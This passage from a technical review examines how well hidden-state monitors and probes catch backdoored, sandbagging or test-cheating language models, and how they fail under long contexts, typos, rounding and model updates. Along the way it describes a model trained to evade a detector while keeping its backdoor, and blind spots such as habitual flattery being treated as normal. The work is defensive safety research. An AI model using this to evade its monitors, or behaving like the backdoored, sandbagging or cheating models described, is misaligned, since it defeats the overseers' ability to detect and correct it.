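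| Task | Llama learned the behaviour | Llama, Mahalanobis distance | Llama, local outlier factor | Llama, new sparse features | Llama, normalising flow | Mistral, local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Subtraction | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Multiplication | yes | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
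| Modular addition | yes | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.965 | 0.999 |
| Squaring | yes | 1.000 | 0.915 | 1.000 | 1.000 | not reported |
| City populations | yes | 0.491 | 0.581 | 0.481 | 0.475 | 0.987 |
| Sentiment | yes | 0.541 | 0.488 | 0.454 | 0.553 | 0.658 |
| Textual inference | no | 0.532 | 0.558 | 0.496 | 0.542 | 0.513 |
| Hemispheres | no | 0.517 | 0.583 | 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.846 |
| Science questions | no | 0.365 | 0.572 | 0.455 | 0.340 | 0.619 |

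On Llama, the detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic and close to chance on every other task. Some of these failures are unsurprising, because Llama never learned to answer differently for the two characters in the last three tasks. But the detectors also failed on populations and sentiment, where it did learn to. On populations, the same kind of score reached 0.987 on Mistral and 0.581 on Llama.

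The published averages do not show this split. Johnston and colleagues report an average of 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on Llama. They say they left out tasks where the model had not learned the behaviour, but 0.741 is the mean of all ten rows. Without the last three rows, the mean would be 0.857. Neither figure describes a typical task, since the five arithmetic tasks average 0.99, while populations and sentiment average 0.52.

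Modelling the normal region with the normalising flow, which can represent curved regions, worked no better than using a plain Mahalanobis distance. When Johnston and colleagues used the probability that the flow assigned to each state, without a reference set, the average AUROC on Llama fell to 0.581.

### What the detectors were responding to

On the modular addition task, Mistral did not learn to answer differently for the two groups of names, yet the local outlier factor separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.999. A detector can therefore score highly by picking up a difference between groups of prompts that has almost no effect on the model's answers.

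Johnston and colleagues also split the test questions by whether the two characters would give the same answer. On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.750 when the answers agreed and 0.712 when they differed. A mechanistic detector should flag both cases, because Bob's method is faulty even when it gives the right answer. However, a detector that responded only to the kind of name in the prompt would produce the same pattern.

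Attribution features are meant to measure the model's computation more directly than hidden states do. For each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention step), they estimate how much the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" would change if the head's output were replaced with its average. On average, these features did no better than hidden states, but they sometimes worked where hidden states failed. For textual inference on Mistral, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with hidden states. This is evidence that distances between hidden states can miss a change in the computation. Simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve the overall results.

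Detection improved when the detector could also use unlabelled test data. One method looked for directions in which the test states varied more than the reference states, and its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. An operator could collect unlabelled conversations too, but anomalous cases were common in this test, and rare ones would add much less variance.

### A second model as the reference

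Instead of comparing a hidden state with states from other prompts, one can compare it with another model's state on the same prompt. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model has no opportunity to copy the hidden behaviour. The score for a new prompt $x$ is the remaining difference between the two models, added up over the layers:

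$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left\lVert h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert$$

A second version ignores the lengths of the vectors and uses the angle between them, which usually separates the cases better.

This design addresses the problem of unusual inputs, because a strange but harmless prompt gets a low score if both models process it the same way. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this with near misses, prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set it off. One backdoor makes the model quote Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter, and a near miss might mention the books calmly. The table gives average scores from the angle version, in standard deviations above the mean for ordinary prompts.

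| Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Four backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues trained | 7.0 to 204.3 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Four backdoors from other researchers | 14.9 to 205.1 | 5.9 to 33.2 |
| Deliberate underperformance on tests (Gemma 2) | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheating on automatically graded code (OLMo) | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Political censorship in released models (Qwen2.5; DeepSeek) | 5.0; 0.9 | −0.3; −0.3 |

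Trigger prompts scored higher than near misses in all 12 models, so the score did not depend on subject matter alone. But in eight of the models, the average near-miss score was also above 1.645, the threshold that 5% of ordinary prompts would exceed if their scores were Gaussian. Haselhorst and colleagues see this as an advantage because their method is meant for an auditor who doesn't know the trigger and can use high scores on related prompts to decide where to look. In a monitor that checks every conversation, the same scores would cause false alarms.

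The evidence for some behaviours is weaker than it appears in the table. Nearly all of the cheating model's extra training was on graded tasks, so a large difference on prompts about grading might come from that training rather than from the cheating. Related prompts also help little when the trigger is an arbitrary password, because no other prompts are close to it in meaning.

An attacker can also train the backdoored model to keep its hidden states close to the clean model's. In the Harry Potter example, a mild version lowered the rank of the Harry Potter prompts from 1st to 31st out of 518 groups, while the backdoor still fired on 48% of its triggers. Stronger versions damaged the backdoor further. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker who evades detection loses the behaviour, but a backdoor that works half the time may be good enough for some attackers.

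### Changes from layer to layer

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* describes a detector that needs only the suspect model and 200 ordinary prompts. It scores the change each layer makes to the hidden state and combines these scores. The tests cover 56 backdoored models, made by combining four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with seven kinds of trigger and two harmful behaviours.

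On Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, fewer than 1% of triggered prompts went undetected on average. The published averages are 4.2% for Llama 3 8B and 1.3% for Qwen2.5 14B, but each leaves out one model on which about 77% went undetected. Including those models raises the averages to 9.4% and 6.8%. The false-alarm rate was 12.5% to 15.7%, above the 10% target, so these results are not comparable with detection rates measured at a 5% false-alarm rate.

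Many of the triggers alter the wording or style of the prompt, so the detector could be responding to unusual text. The pattern across layers suggests that this is not the full explanation. In Gemma, single-layer scores detected triggered prompts with an average AUROC of 0.518 in the first third of the network and 0.955 in the last third. If the detector were responding only to odd wording, the early layers should also give a signal. This evidence is not conclusive, because the detector reads the last token of the prompt, and in the early layers attention may not yet have carried the trigger's effect to that position. For jailbreaks, the signal was strongest in the first few layers, and the paper attributes it to unusual patterns of tokens.

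The detector also depends on a well-matched reference set. It caught every instruction injected into emails and coding questions, but only when calibrated on prompts from the same setting. Ordinary instructions did not work as a reference set for either setting, which is another failure of premise 4.

### Neither design needs low dimension

Neither detector estimates a low-dimensional region. Haselhorst and colleagues describe ordinary computation as a "benign manifold", but their score subtracts one full hidden state from another. That score would be the same whatever the dimension of the normal states. The method does require that the clean model, after training on 10,000 prompts, also matches the suspect model on harmless prompts it has not seen.

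The layerwise method uses all 4,096 coordinates in Llama 3 8B instead of selecting a few directions. It therefore lacks the noise reduction that using fewer dimensions could provide, so it can detect only large shifts. If the coordinates varied independently, the method applied to a single layer with a 10% false alarm rate would catch 95% of triggered prompts only if the trigger moved every coordinate by about 0.26 standard deviations, or one coordinate by about 17. Detecting a subtler change might require identifying which directions to ignore.

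### Failures that nobody installed

These tests support premise 3 in many cases for behaviours that researchers install, though success on one task or model does not reliably carry over to another. Installed behaviours are probably easier to detect than misbehaviour that arises on its own, because they usually have a narrow trigger and come from a separate round of training that teaches the model to switch sharply between two ways of responding. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoors they trained may be easier to expose than behaviours that emerge naturally.

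A general tendency may have no trigger. If a model flatters users in most conversations, its reference set will contain flattery, and the monitor will treat it as normal. Something similar happened in the two models that *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* excludes from its averages. They produced the backdoor's output on ordinary prompts too, and the scores for triggered and ordinary prompts almost overlapped. A matched reference model has the same weakness, because it will copy any behaviour that appears in its training prompts.

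The censorship results come closest to testing behaviour that nobody installed for an experiment, but they are the weakest in the table. They do not show whether the developers intended the behaviour, because ordinary post-training can change how a model handles political subjects.

Models make reasoning errors without being trained to make them. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems by two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They had the model restart from many points in each solution and counted how often it reached the right answer. The fatal step is the first one from which the success rate stays at or below 10%. Many wrong solutions have such a step partway through.

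They then measured how far the hidden state at each step lay from the states in correct solutions to the same problem. Using the same problem keeps the subject fixed, so an unfamiliar topic can't explain a large distance. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the distance separated the fatal step from the other steps with an AUROC of 0.56. A score that used only the step's position in the solution reached 0.74, because fatal steps tend to come late. For the smaller model, the distance scored 0.55, while position scored 0.63 on one set of solutions and 0.69 on another.

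Training a probe on labelled fatal steps did not fix this failure on the smaller model. The probe came within two steps of the fatal step in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule based only on the length of the solution. Better data might reveal a signal, however. The labels are noisy because they depend on between 4 and 16 restarts at each point, and the stored hidden states came from up to 512 tokens before the end of each step.

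A mathematical mistake also differs from deception. It can come from the same computation that produces correct steps, and then there is no unusual process to detect. The experiment therefore does not show that detectors would miss spontaneous deception. It does provide a baseline that other tests need, because any detector that reads hidden states throughout an answer should have to beat a rule that uses only position.

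## How hidden states shift while the model stays the same

Premise 5 says that the normal region stays where the designers estimated it. This can fail even if nobody changes the model, because conversations get longer, users make typing errors and processors round numbers. Hidden states can shift in three ways, and each harms a different kind of monitor:

- The whole region can move as text accumulates. Harmless states late in a conversation may then lie outside a region estimated from short prompts, so a monitor fitted to safe data raises false alarms.
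- A direction inside the region can change meaning. This harms supervised probes, because they depend on what a direction stands for. A monitor fitted to safe data may give the same scores as before, since states can trade places without leaving the region.
- A single state can jitter, which means that a trivial detail moves it while the region stays where it is. This mostly harms monitors that read one position, and it can change the decision for any case near the threshold.

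### More variation at later positions

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how the spread of hidden states in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B depends on position in the text. They compared the states at each position across many texts. They call their measure an intrinsic dimension, but it is a version of the participation ratio that leaves out self-pairs and does not subtract the mean. The estimate rose steadily with position. It stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text, so the rise comes from position and not from the overall mix of states.

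Because the mean is not subtracted, the estimate can rise either because later states vary in more directions or because they share less of a common component. If random pairs of states have an average cosine of 0.5, the estimate cannot exceed 4, but at an average of 0.2 the limit is 25. Either change would make a reference set of early states a poor description of later ones. Lubana and colleagues did not test a monitor, so an operator cannot use their results to predict how many false alarms to expect.

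Monitors that follow a path of hidden states have a related problem. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between successive steps of the path in Gemma 2 27B. They gave the model random walks over a hidden grid of words. As the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the path became straighter in the middle layers and the model got better at predicting which words could come next. In tasks that give a few solved examples before a question, the path did not straighten consistently. A score based on how sharply the path turns would therefore need reference texts similar in length and kind to the text being monitored.

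### Factual answers that change sides

The most striking reversals come from work at Google DeepMind. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly studied Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions with known answers, presented each question with both "Yes" and "No" as the model's reply, and recorded the hidden state at the reply. They then trained a logistic regression to separate factual replies from non-factual ones, holding out a tenth of the general questions. If $\phi$ is the classifier's score before it becomes a probability, the margin is

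$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \left[\phi(q, a_q^{+}) - \phi(q, a_q^{-})\right]$$

where $a_q^{+}$ is the factual reply to question $q$ and $a_q^{-}$ the other one. A negative margin means that false replies score as more factual than true ones.

The first version of this direction failed easily. When Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of false answers, the margin turned negative. The direction may have followed the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore refitted it with opposite-day copies of the general questions in the training data, so that true replies had to score high with and without the opposite-day instruction.

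They then tested the refitted direction during two conversations: a published exchange about whether the model is conscious, and a role play about chakras in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma wrote neither script, but the researchers replayed both as if it had written the replies. The margin on general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but in both conversations it reversed on questions about the subject being discussed.

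Gemma's answers changed too. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions and from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The chakra result is easier to interpret, because the consciousness test has to count "No" as the factual answer to questions such as whether the model has subjective experience.

Since the answers and the margin changed together, the refitted direction may still follow the answer that suits the model's current role. Lampinen and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories the user had asked for changed it much less. When they extended the chakra conversation with a turn in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin recovered substantially but not completely.

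The reversal also appeared when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and almost absent in the 4-billion one. For Qwen3 14B they could repeat only the opposite-day test, because that model answered the consciousness questions at about chance level even without a conversation. The tests covered few conversations and mostly one family of models, so they show that reversals can happen but don't establish how often.

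Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states to change the model's behaviour. They fitted a different direction that predicts whether the model will say "Yes", using the hidden states at the token just before the reply. With no earlier conversation, adding this direction pushed Gemma towards "Yes". It still did so after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it pushed Gemma towards "No". An operator who tests steering in one long conversation therefore can't assume it will work in another.

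These results all concern directions fitted to labels, so we can only infer what they imply for a region of safe states. If true and false replies only swap places along one axis, the set of states as a whole does not change. An anomaly score would then raise no extra false alarms, but it would also miss the false replies. In the consciousness conversation, the scores of true and false replies also moved together towards the non-factual side, which suggests that part of the change was a shift of the whole set. Lampinen and colleagues did not measure whether the states left the region that ordinary prompts occupy.

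### Long prompts and diluted scores

Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained supervised probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). The training data contained short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations. They made the long test prompts by placing a request before, after or among code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

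A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. Dilution by harmless tokens alone can cause such a failure, even if no hidden state changes. If each token of a 50-token attack scores 5 and each harmless token scores −1, the average is 5 over the attack alone but −0.9997 over a 900,000-token prompt that contains it.

The table shows how other ways of combining the token scores performed. An attention probe weights tokens by learned importance before averaging. The rolling version does this within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. MultiMax computes several learned scores for each token, takes the highest value of each score across the tokens, and adds these values.

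| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
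| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 learned scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The two linear rows suggest that dilution is the main cause. Both use weights from the same kind of training and differ only in how they combine scores. With the highest running average, the probe catches 98.3% of long attacks, so its direction still picks out harmful tokens deep inside a long prompt. But it also flags 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, which makes it unusable on its own.

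Taking the highest score avoids dilution, but longer prompts then have more chances to cause a false alarm, as with any monitor that checks every token. If tokens were independent, a threshold with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on a 1,000-token prompt would have a 59% chance on a 900,000-token one. The rolling probe avoids most of this increase by requiring a high average over ten tokens. It nearly matches the probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train.

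None of these changes fixes the other shifts. The rolling probe still misses about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful intent emerges gradually, even though its training data included synthetic examples. Part of the difficulty is that these attacks are hard to detect by any method, since Gemini 2.5 Flash misses 13.5% of them when it reads the text. Kramár and colleagues had lower overall error when they sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts with the least certain rolling-probe scores, although the error bars are wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses to detect misuse of Gemini.

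### Typing errors

A typing error can change a model's hidden state a great deal while barely affecting how the model understands the request. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, replaced single letters with letters from neighbouring keys in 100 prompts and compared the hidden states with those of the clean prompts. In three models from different developers, the state at the mistyped token rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average, with almost no change in length. A 50-degree rotation moves a vector by about 85% of its length. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of the rotation remained.

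*Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, Zenity Labs' summary of the study, points out that two unrelated prompts differ by only 34.6 degrees. This comparison exaggerates the effect of an error because the 34.6 degrees come from the marker at the end of the user's message, which is the same token in every prompt, while the larger rotation occurs at a token that the error has changed. At the end marker, an error ten tokens earlier causes a rotation of 4.7 degrees. Errors near the end cause larger rotations. Replacing a final question mark with a slash rotates the marker's state by 26.4 degrees, and misspelling "France" in a short question about its capital rotates it by 44.2 degrees, though the model still answers that question correctly.

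To measure the effect on decisions, David and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state at the end marker in one late layer. They then added typing errors to each test prompt, averaging 3.3 character edits, mostly near the end. At a 1% false-alarm rate, detection fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. At 5%, it fell from 99.5% to 96.7%, so the probe missed more than six times as many malicious prompts. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The probe did worse on sources absent from its training data, where it detected 38.9% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, even without typing errors.

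Pooling over tokens (combining the states or scores of several positions) works well when the errors are concentrated. The table shows the change in detection rate, in percentage points, at a 1% false alarm rate.

| What the probe reads | Errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| End marker only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Average over the whole message, after a small network at each token | −0.3 | −16.8 |
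| Whole message, weighted by learned importance | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

When every second word contains an error, a plain average includes few clean tokens. Some of that loss may not be due to jitter, because this much corruption also changed many of the models' replies and sometimes made a model comply with a request it had refused.

David and colleagues found a remedy that needs fewer resources for a probe that reads one position. They append a fixed 30-token instruction after the user's message, read the state at the end of it, and remove the instruction before the model starts its reply. A probe retrained at this position detected 99.3% of cases on clean prompts and 98.7% on prompts with typing errors near the end. Adding typing errors to the training data instead gave 93.8% on prompts with errors. The suffix might also suit a monitor fitted to safe data,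 though this is untested. Every reference state would be read at the same token, so differences between final words would no longer spread the states apart.

### Rounding and batch size

Rounding also changes hidden states slightly, by an amount that depends on how the operator runs the model. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Processors can group additions differently when they handle a different number of prompts at once, so the same prompt can produce slightly different states.

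Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In bfloat16, changing the batch size between 4, 8 and 16 prompts typically moved a prompt's last state by 0.5% to 1.3% of the state's length. This changed 0.14% of the verdicts from sentiment and spam probes. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size changed none of the verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

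The differences grow once the model starts writing, because a tiny change can determine which of two almost equally likely tokens it picks. By the twentieth generated token, changing the batch size in bfloat16 had led the two runs to produce different tokens in a quarter of cases. Across all the settings that Khatri compared, including different number formats, 2.8% of the probe's verdicts changed at that position. The rate was 0.15% where the two runs had written the same tokens and 12.9% where they had not. Most of these changes therefore occurred because the probe was applied to a different text, not because noise in the state caused an error.

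Most of these verdict changes don't show up in overall accuracy, because about as many go in one direction as in the other. At the twentieth token, accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points. Khatri notes that safety monitors may be more sensitive, because their tasks are harder and more cases lie close to the threshold.

Khatri also found that a state's ten nearest neighbours differed slightly between runs in bfloat16, with an average overlap of 0.95 at the end of the prompt. He infers that this affects monitors based on neighbours or clusters more than probes, but he did not test such monitors. The risk depends on how a monitor computes its score. When a state moves slightly, its distance to the $k$-th nearest reference state changes by at most the distance it moved, even if its neighbours change. A monitor with a different threshold for each cluster is more fragile, because a small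 movement across a cluster boundary can change which threshold applies.

### Wider regions and separate thresholds

The evidence for pooling comes from supervised probes. A monitor fitted to safe data could also pool its anomaly scores, but it would need held-out conversations of every length to set a threshold for the maximum score. Pooling also doesn't help when a direction has reversed, because combining many wrong scores still gives a wrong answer.

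Another option is to add long conversations to the reference set. The closest test of this is Kramár and colleagues' attention probe, which missed 87.9% of long attacks before training on long prompts and 1.3% afterwards. But that probe was trained on labelled attacks. A monitor with only safe examples has to widen the region it treats as normal to include the new states, and the wider region can also include unsafe ones.

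Suppose safe states, measured along one direction, average 0 early in a conversation and 6 late in it, with a standard deviation of 1 at each stage. Unsafe behaviour moves an early state to 5 and a late state to 1. The table compares four monitors, each with a threshold that flags 5% of the safe states used to set it. The mixed reference set has equal numbers of early and late states.

| Monitor | Late safe states flagged | Early unsafe state at 5 | Late unsafe state at 1 |
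|---|---|---|---|
| Early reference set only | nearly all | caught | missed |
| Mixed reference set, one centre and threshold | 5% | missed | missed |
| Early centre, separate thresholds | 5% | caught | missed |
| Separate centres and thresholds | 5% | caught | caught |

The mixed reference set eliminates the false alarms, but the monitor then misses both unsafe states. Fitting two clusters to the set would not help, because the early unsafe state lies among safe late states and differs from them only in its position in the conversation. Separate thresholds for early and late states fix the false-alarm rate without widening the normal region for early states, but the monitor still measures late states from the wrong centre. It needs a separate description of the normal region for each range of positions.

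Setting a separate threshold for each range of positions requires more data, as it does for clusters. For a 5% target, Chen and colleagues' formula guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5.7% when all 41,000 held-out examples are used to set one threshold. If a designer divides the examples evenly among 20 ranges, the guaranteed limit rises to 8.0% in any one range. Long conversations are probably rarer than short ones, so the late ranges would have fewer examples. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts and did not compare thresholds by position, so their results do not show how much this design would help.

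Someone also has to keep conversations such as the chakra role play out of the reference set. Otherwise the monitor will treat the model's falsehoods as normal, as it would habitual flattery.

A monitor could instead compare each state with earlier states in the same conversation. Lubana and colleagues found that the previous 500 states can account for up to 80% of the variance at a position, whereas 500 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would account for about 12%. They split each state into a part predictable from the context and a new part, and an anomaly score could use only the new part. They built this method to interpret models and did not test it as a monitor. Such a score could miss a gradual change, because each step would look normal given the ones before it.

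## How hidden states shift when the model is updated

Operators also change the model itself, by compressing it to save money, training it further for a particular customer or replacing it with a newer version. Any of these updates can move the normal region away from where it was when the monitor was trained.

### A quarter turn

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates. A typical safe state is at (2, 0) and a typical unsafe one at (0, 2), so a supervised probe that flags every state with a second coordinate above 1 classifies both correctly. An update then rotates all hidden states 90° anticlockwise around the origin and adjusts the later layers to match, so the model gives the same answers as before. The safe state is now at (0, 2), where the unsafe one was, and the unsafe state is at (−2, 0). They are still 2.83 apart, but the probe now flags the safe state and misses the unsafe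 one.

An anomaly score fails differently. Suppose the monitor scores each state by its distance from (2, 0) and flags any score above 1. Before the update, the safe state scores 0 and the unsafe one 2.83. Afterwards they score 2.83 and 4, so the monitor flags both, but the operator can at least see from the many false alarms that something has changed. A half turn would also reverse the ranking, since the safe state would score 4 and the unsafe one 2.83.

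Measuring the region's dimension again after an update can't show whether the region has moved, because a rotation preserves all distances and therefore the dimension.

Even a small rotation can greatly change a score that depends on directions in which the states vary little, as the Mahalanobis distance does. In the earlier example, with variances of 100, 1 and 0.01, a state 10 units from the mean along the first axis scores 1. If an update rotates the states around their mean by five degrees, from the first axis towards the third, this state moves 0.87 units along the third axis. The standard deviation there is only 0.1, so the score rises to 8.8. A probe that reads only the second coordinate would give the same answer as before.

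### Old probes on updated models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained supervised probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes on them. Each probe reads the last token of the prompt at one of six layers. It is trained to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, or unsafe prompts among similar-looking safe ones. Duan calls this last task refusal-compliance.

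Five of the 12 updates are forms of quantisation, which stores or processes a model's numbers with fewer bits. The other seven use LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices, called adapters, to add to them. Duan trained three adapters, one for general instructions, one for refusals and one for removing personal information from text. Duan ran each adapter both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights, which makes six updates. The seventh is QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a 4-bit model.

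In the table, a case is one combination of model, task, update, layer and training subsample. A large drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and an unusable probe is one with an AUROC below 0.70 after the update.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
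| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is very large and appears in both models. But there is less evidence than the number of cases suggests, because all the fine-tuning results come from eight adapters, four per model. Merging an adapter into the weights hardly affected the results, so the merged cases nearly duplicate the unmerged ones. The table also doesn't establish Duan's conclusion that QLoRA is especially damaging, because the QLoRA row covers only a refusal adapter while the LoRA row averages over three kinds of adapter.

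The frequency of large drops varied as much between tasks as between updates. Across all updates, large drops occurred in 57.1% of cases for personal information, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal-compliance. Duan suggests that personal information may lie in low-variance directions, which fine-tuning displaces more easily. If so, anomaly scores that give most weight to those directions could be especially vulnerable to fine-tuning.

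AUROC understates some of the damage. For high-stakes situations, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but the median detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. AUROC would also stay the same if an update raised every score by the same amount, although an unchanged threshold would then flag many more harmless prompts. The good results for quantisation therefore don't guarantee that a monitor can keep its old threshold.

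How much a monitor degrades may also depend on whether it reads the prompt or the response. In a smaller test of 12 cases, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the response and by 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. Chen and colleagues' detectors read the end of the response.

### Predicting which probes fail

Duan also tried to predict how much an update would degrade the probes before running them on the updated model. The predictors used the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of the original hidden states. Duan measured their success by the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUROC, and compared them with the best simple average over past cases.

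| What the predictor had not seen | Best simple average | Best trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The specific update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| The monitoring task | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| The model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| The whole family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

The last row probably makes the predictor look better than it is. Duan treats LoRA and merged LoRA as separate families, so when one was held out for testing, the other stayed in the training data with nearly identical results. The gain on an unseen model was small, and because there were only two models, the predictor had just one to learn from each time.

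Prediction could still help an operator with many monitors decide which to check first. When 30% of the cases could be rechecked, the predictor's ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives. An operator with one monitor and a labelled test set can run the test instead.

### The collapse at one degree

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a much more severe failure, in which a classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50 after a change they describe as a rotation of about one degree. They had trained the classifier, a logistic regression, to detect toxic comments from the last-token states of two Qwen models, with every state scaled to length 1. They made the change by adding artificial noise to the stored states and scaling them back to length 1, without updating either model.

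For their main kind of noise, the angle is wrong. The formula in their appendix adds an independent random number with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every coordinate. A state with 896 coordinates then receives noise of length

$$\lVert \varepsilon \rVert \approx 0.02\sqrt{896} \approx 0.60$$

Random noise in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to the state, so the angle of rotation is

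$$\theta \approx \arctan(0.60) \approx 31^\circ$$

With 1,024 coordinates, the other dimension they give, the angle would be 33 degrees. So if their code follows the formula, the noise was 60% as long as the state. One degree would be correct if the noise had a total length of 0.02, as in another version of their test, which adds the same small vector to every state.

Sahoo and colleagues report that this version also brought the AUROC close to 0.5 at the largest magnitude, which is hard to explain. Adding the same vector to every state adds the same amount to every score of a linear classifier. This leaves the ranking of the scores unchanged, and AUROC depends only on that ranking. Scaling the states back to length 1 should alter the ranking only slightly. The discrepancy suggests that the code doesn't match the formula, or that something else in the evaluation broke the classifier.

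Their explanation of the collapse doesn't fit either. They estimate a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 at a noise level of 0.02 and say that classification falls to chance at around this ratio. But a ratio of 2.79 means that the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.6 when the score has a size of 1. This would change the sign of the score in about 5% of cases, far below the 50% error rate of random guessing.

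Artificial noise also simulates an update poorly. Independent noise differs from one input to the next, so no fixed correction can remove it. An update applies the same new weights to every input, so its effect is more systematic and can often be reversed. When Duan retrained probes on updated models, the probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost performance. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that their noise may not resemble the effects of real updates.

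Their confidence measurements are still useful. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 52%, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. A linear probe can therefore be wrong with high confidence when the states move, so operators shouldn't rely on a drop in confidence to warn them. The researchers also argue that instruction tuning makes toxic text harder to detect, but they compared a 0.6-billion-parameter base model with a 4-billion-parameter tuned model, so the difference could come from size.

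### Probes that expire during training

Further training can make a probe useless. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, fitted probes to models partway through training and found that their performance fell to near chance within 1,500 more steps in all three runs. The hidden states still contained the information the probes had detected. An affine map, which multiplies a state by a matrix and adds a constant vector, restored the probes' performance after being fitted on about 7,000 pairs of old and new states. Such maps also worked between separately trained models, where unadjusted probes had failed in all six pairings.

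The best rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Almost full recovery required a map that also stretched or sheared the states in 16 to 64 directions. Training had therefore changed the shape of the set of states as well as its position, so the quarter turn describes only part of what an update does. A monitor that measures distances can fail after such a change even if someone applies the best rotation to the new states.

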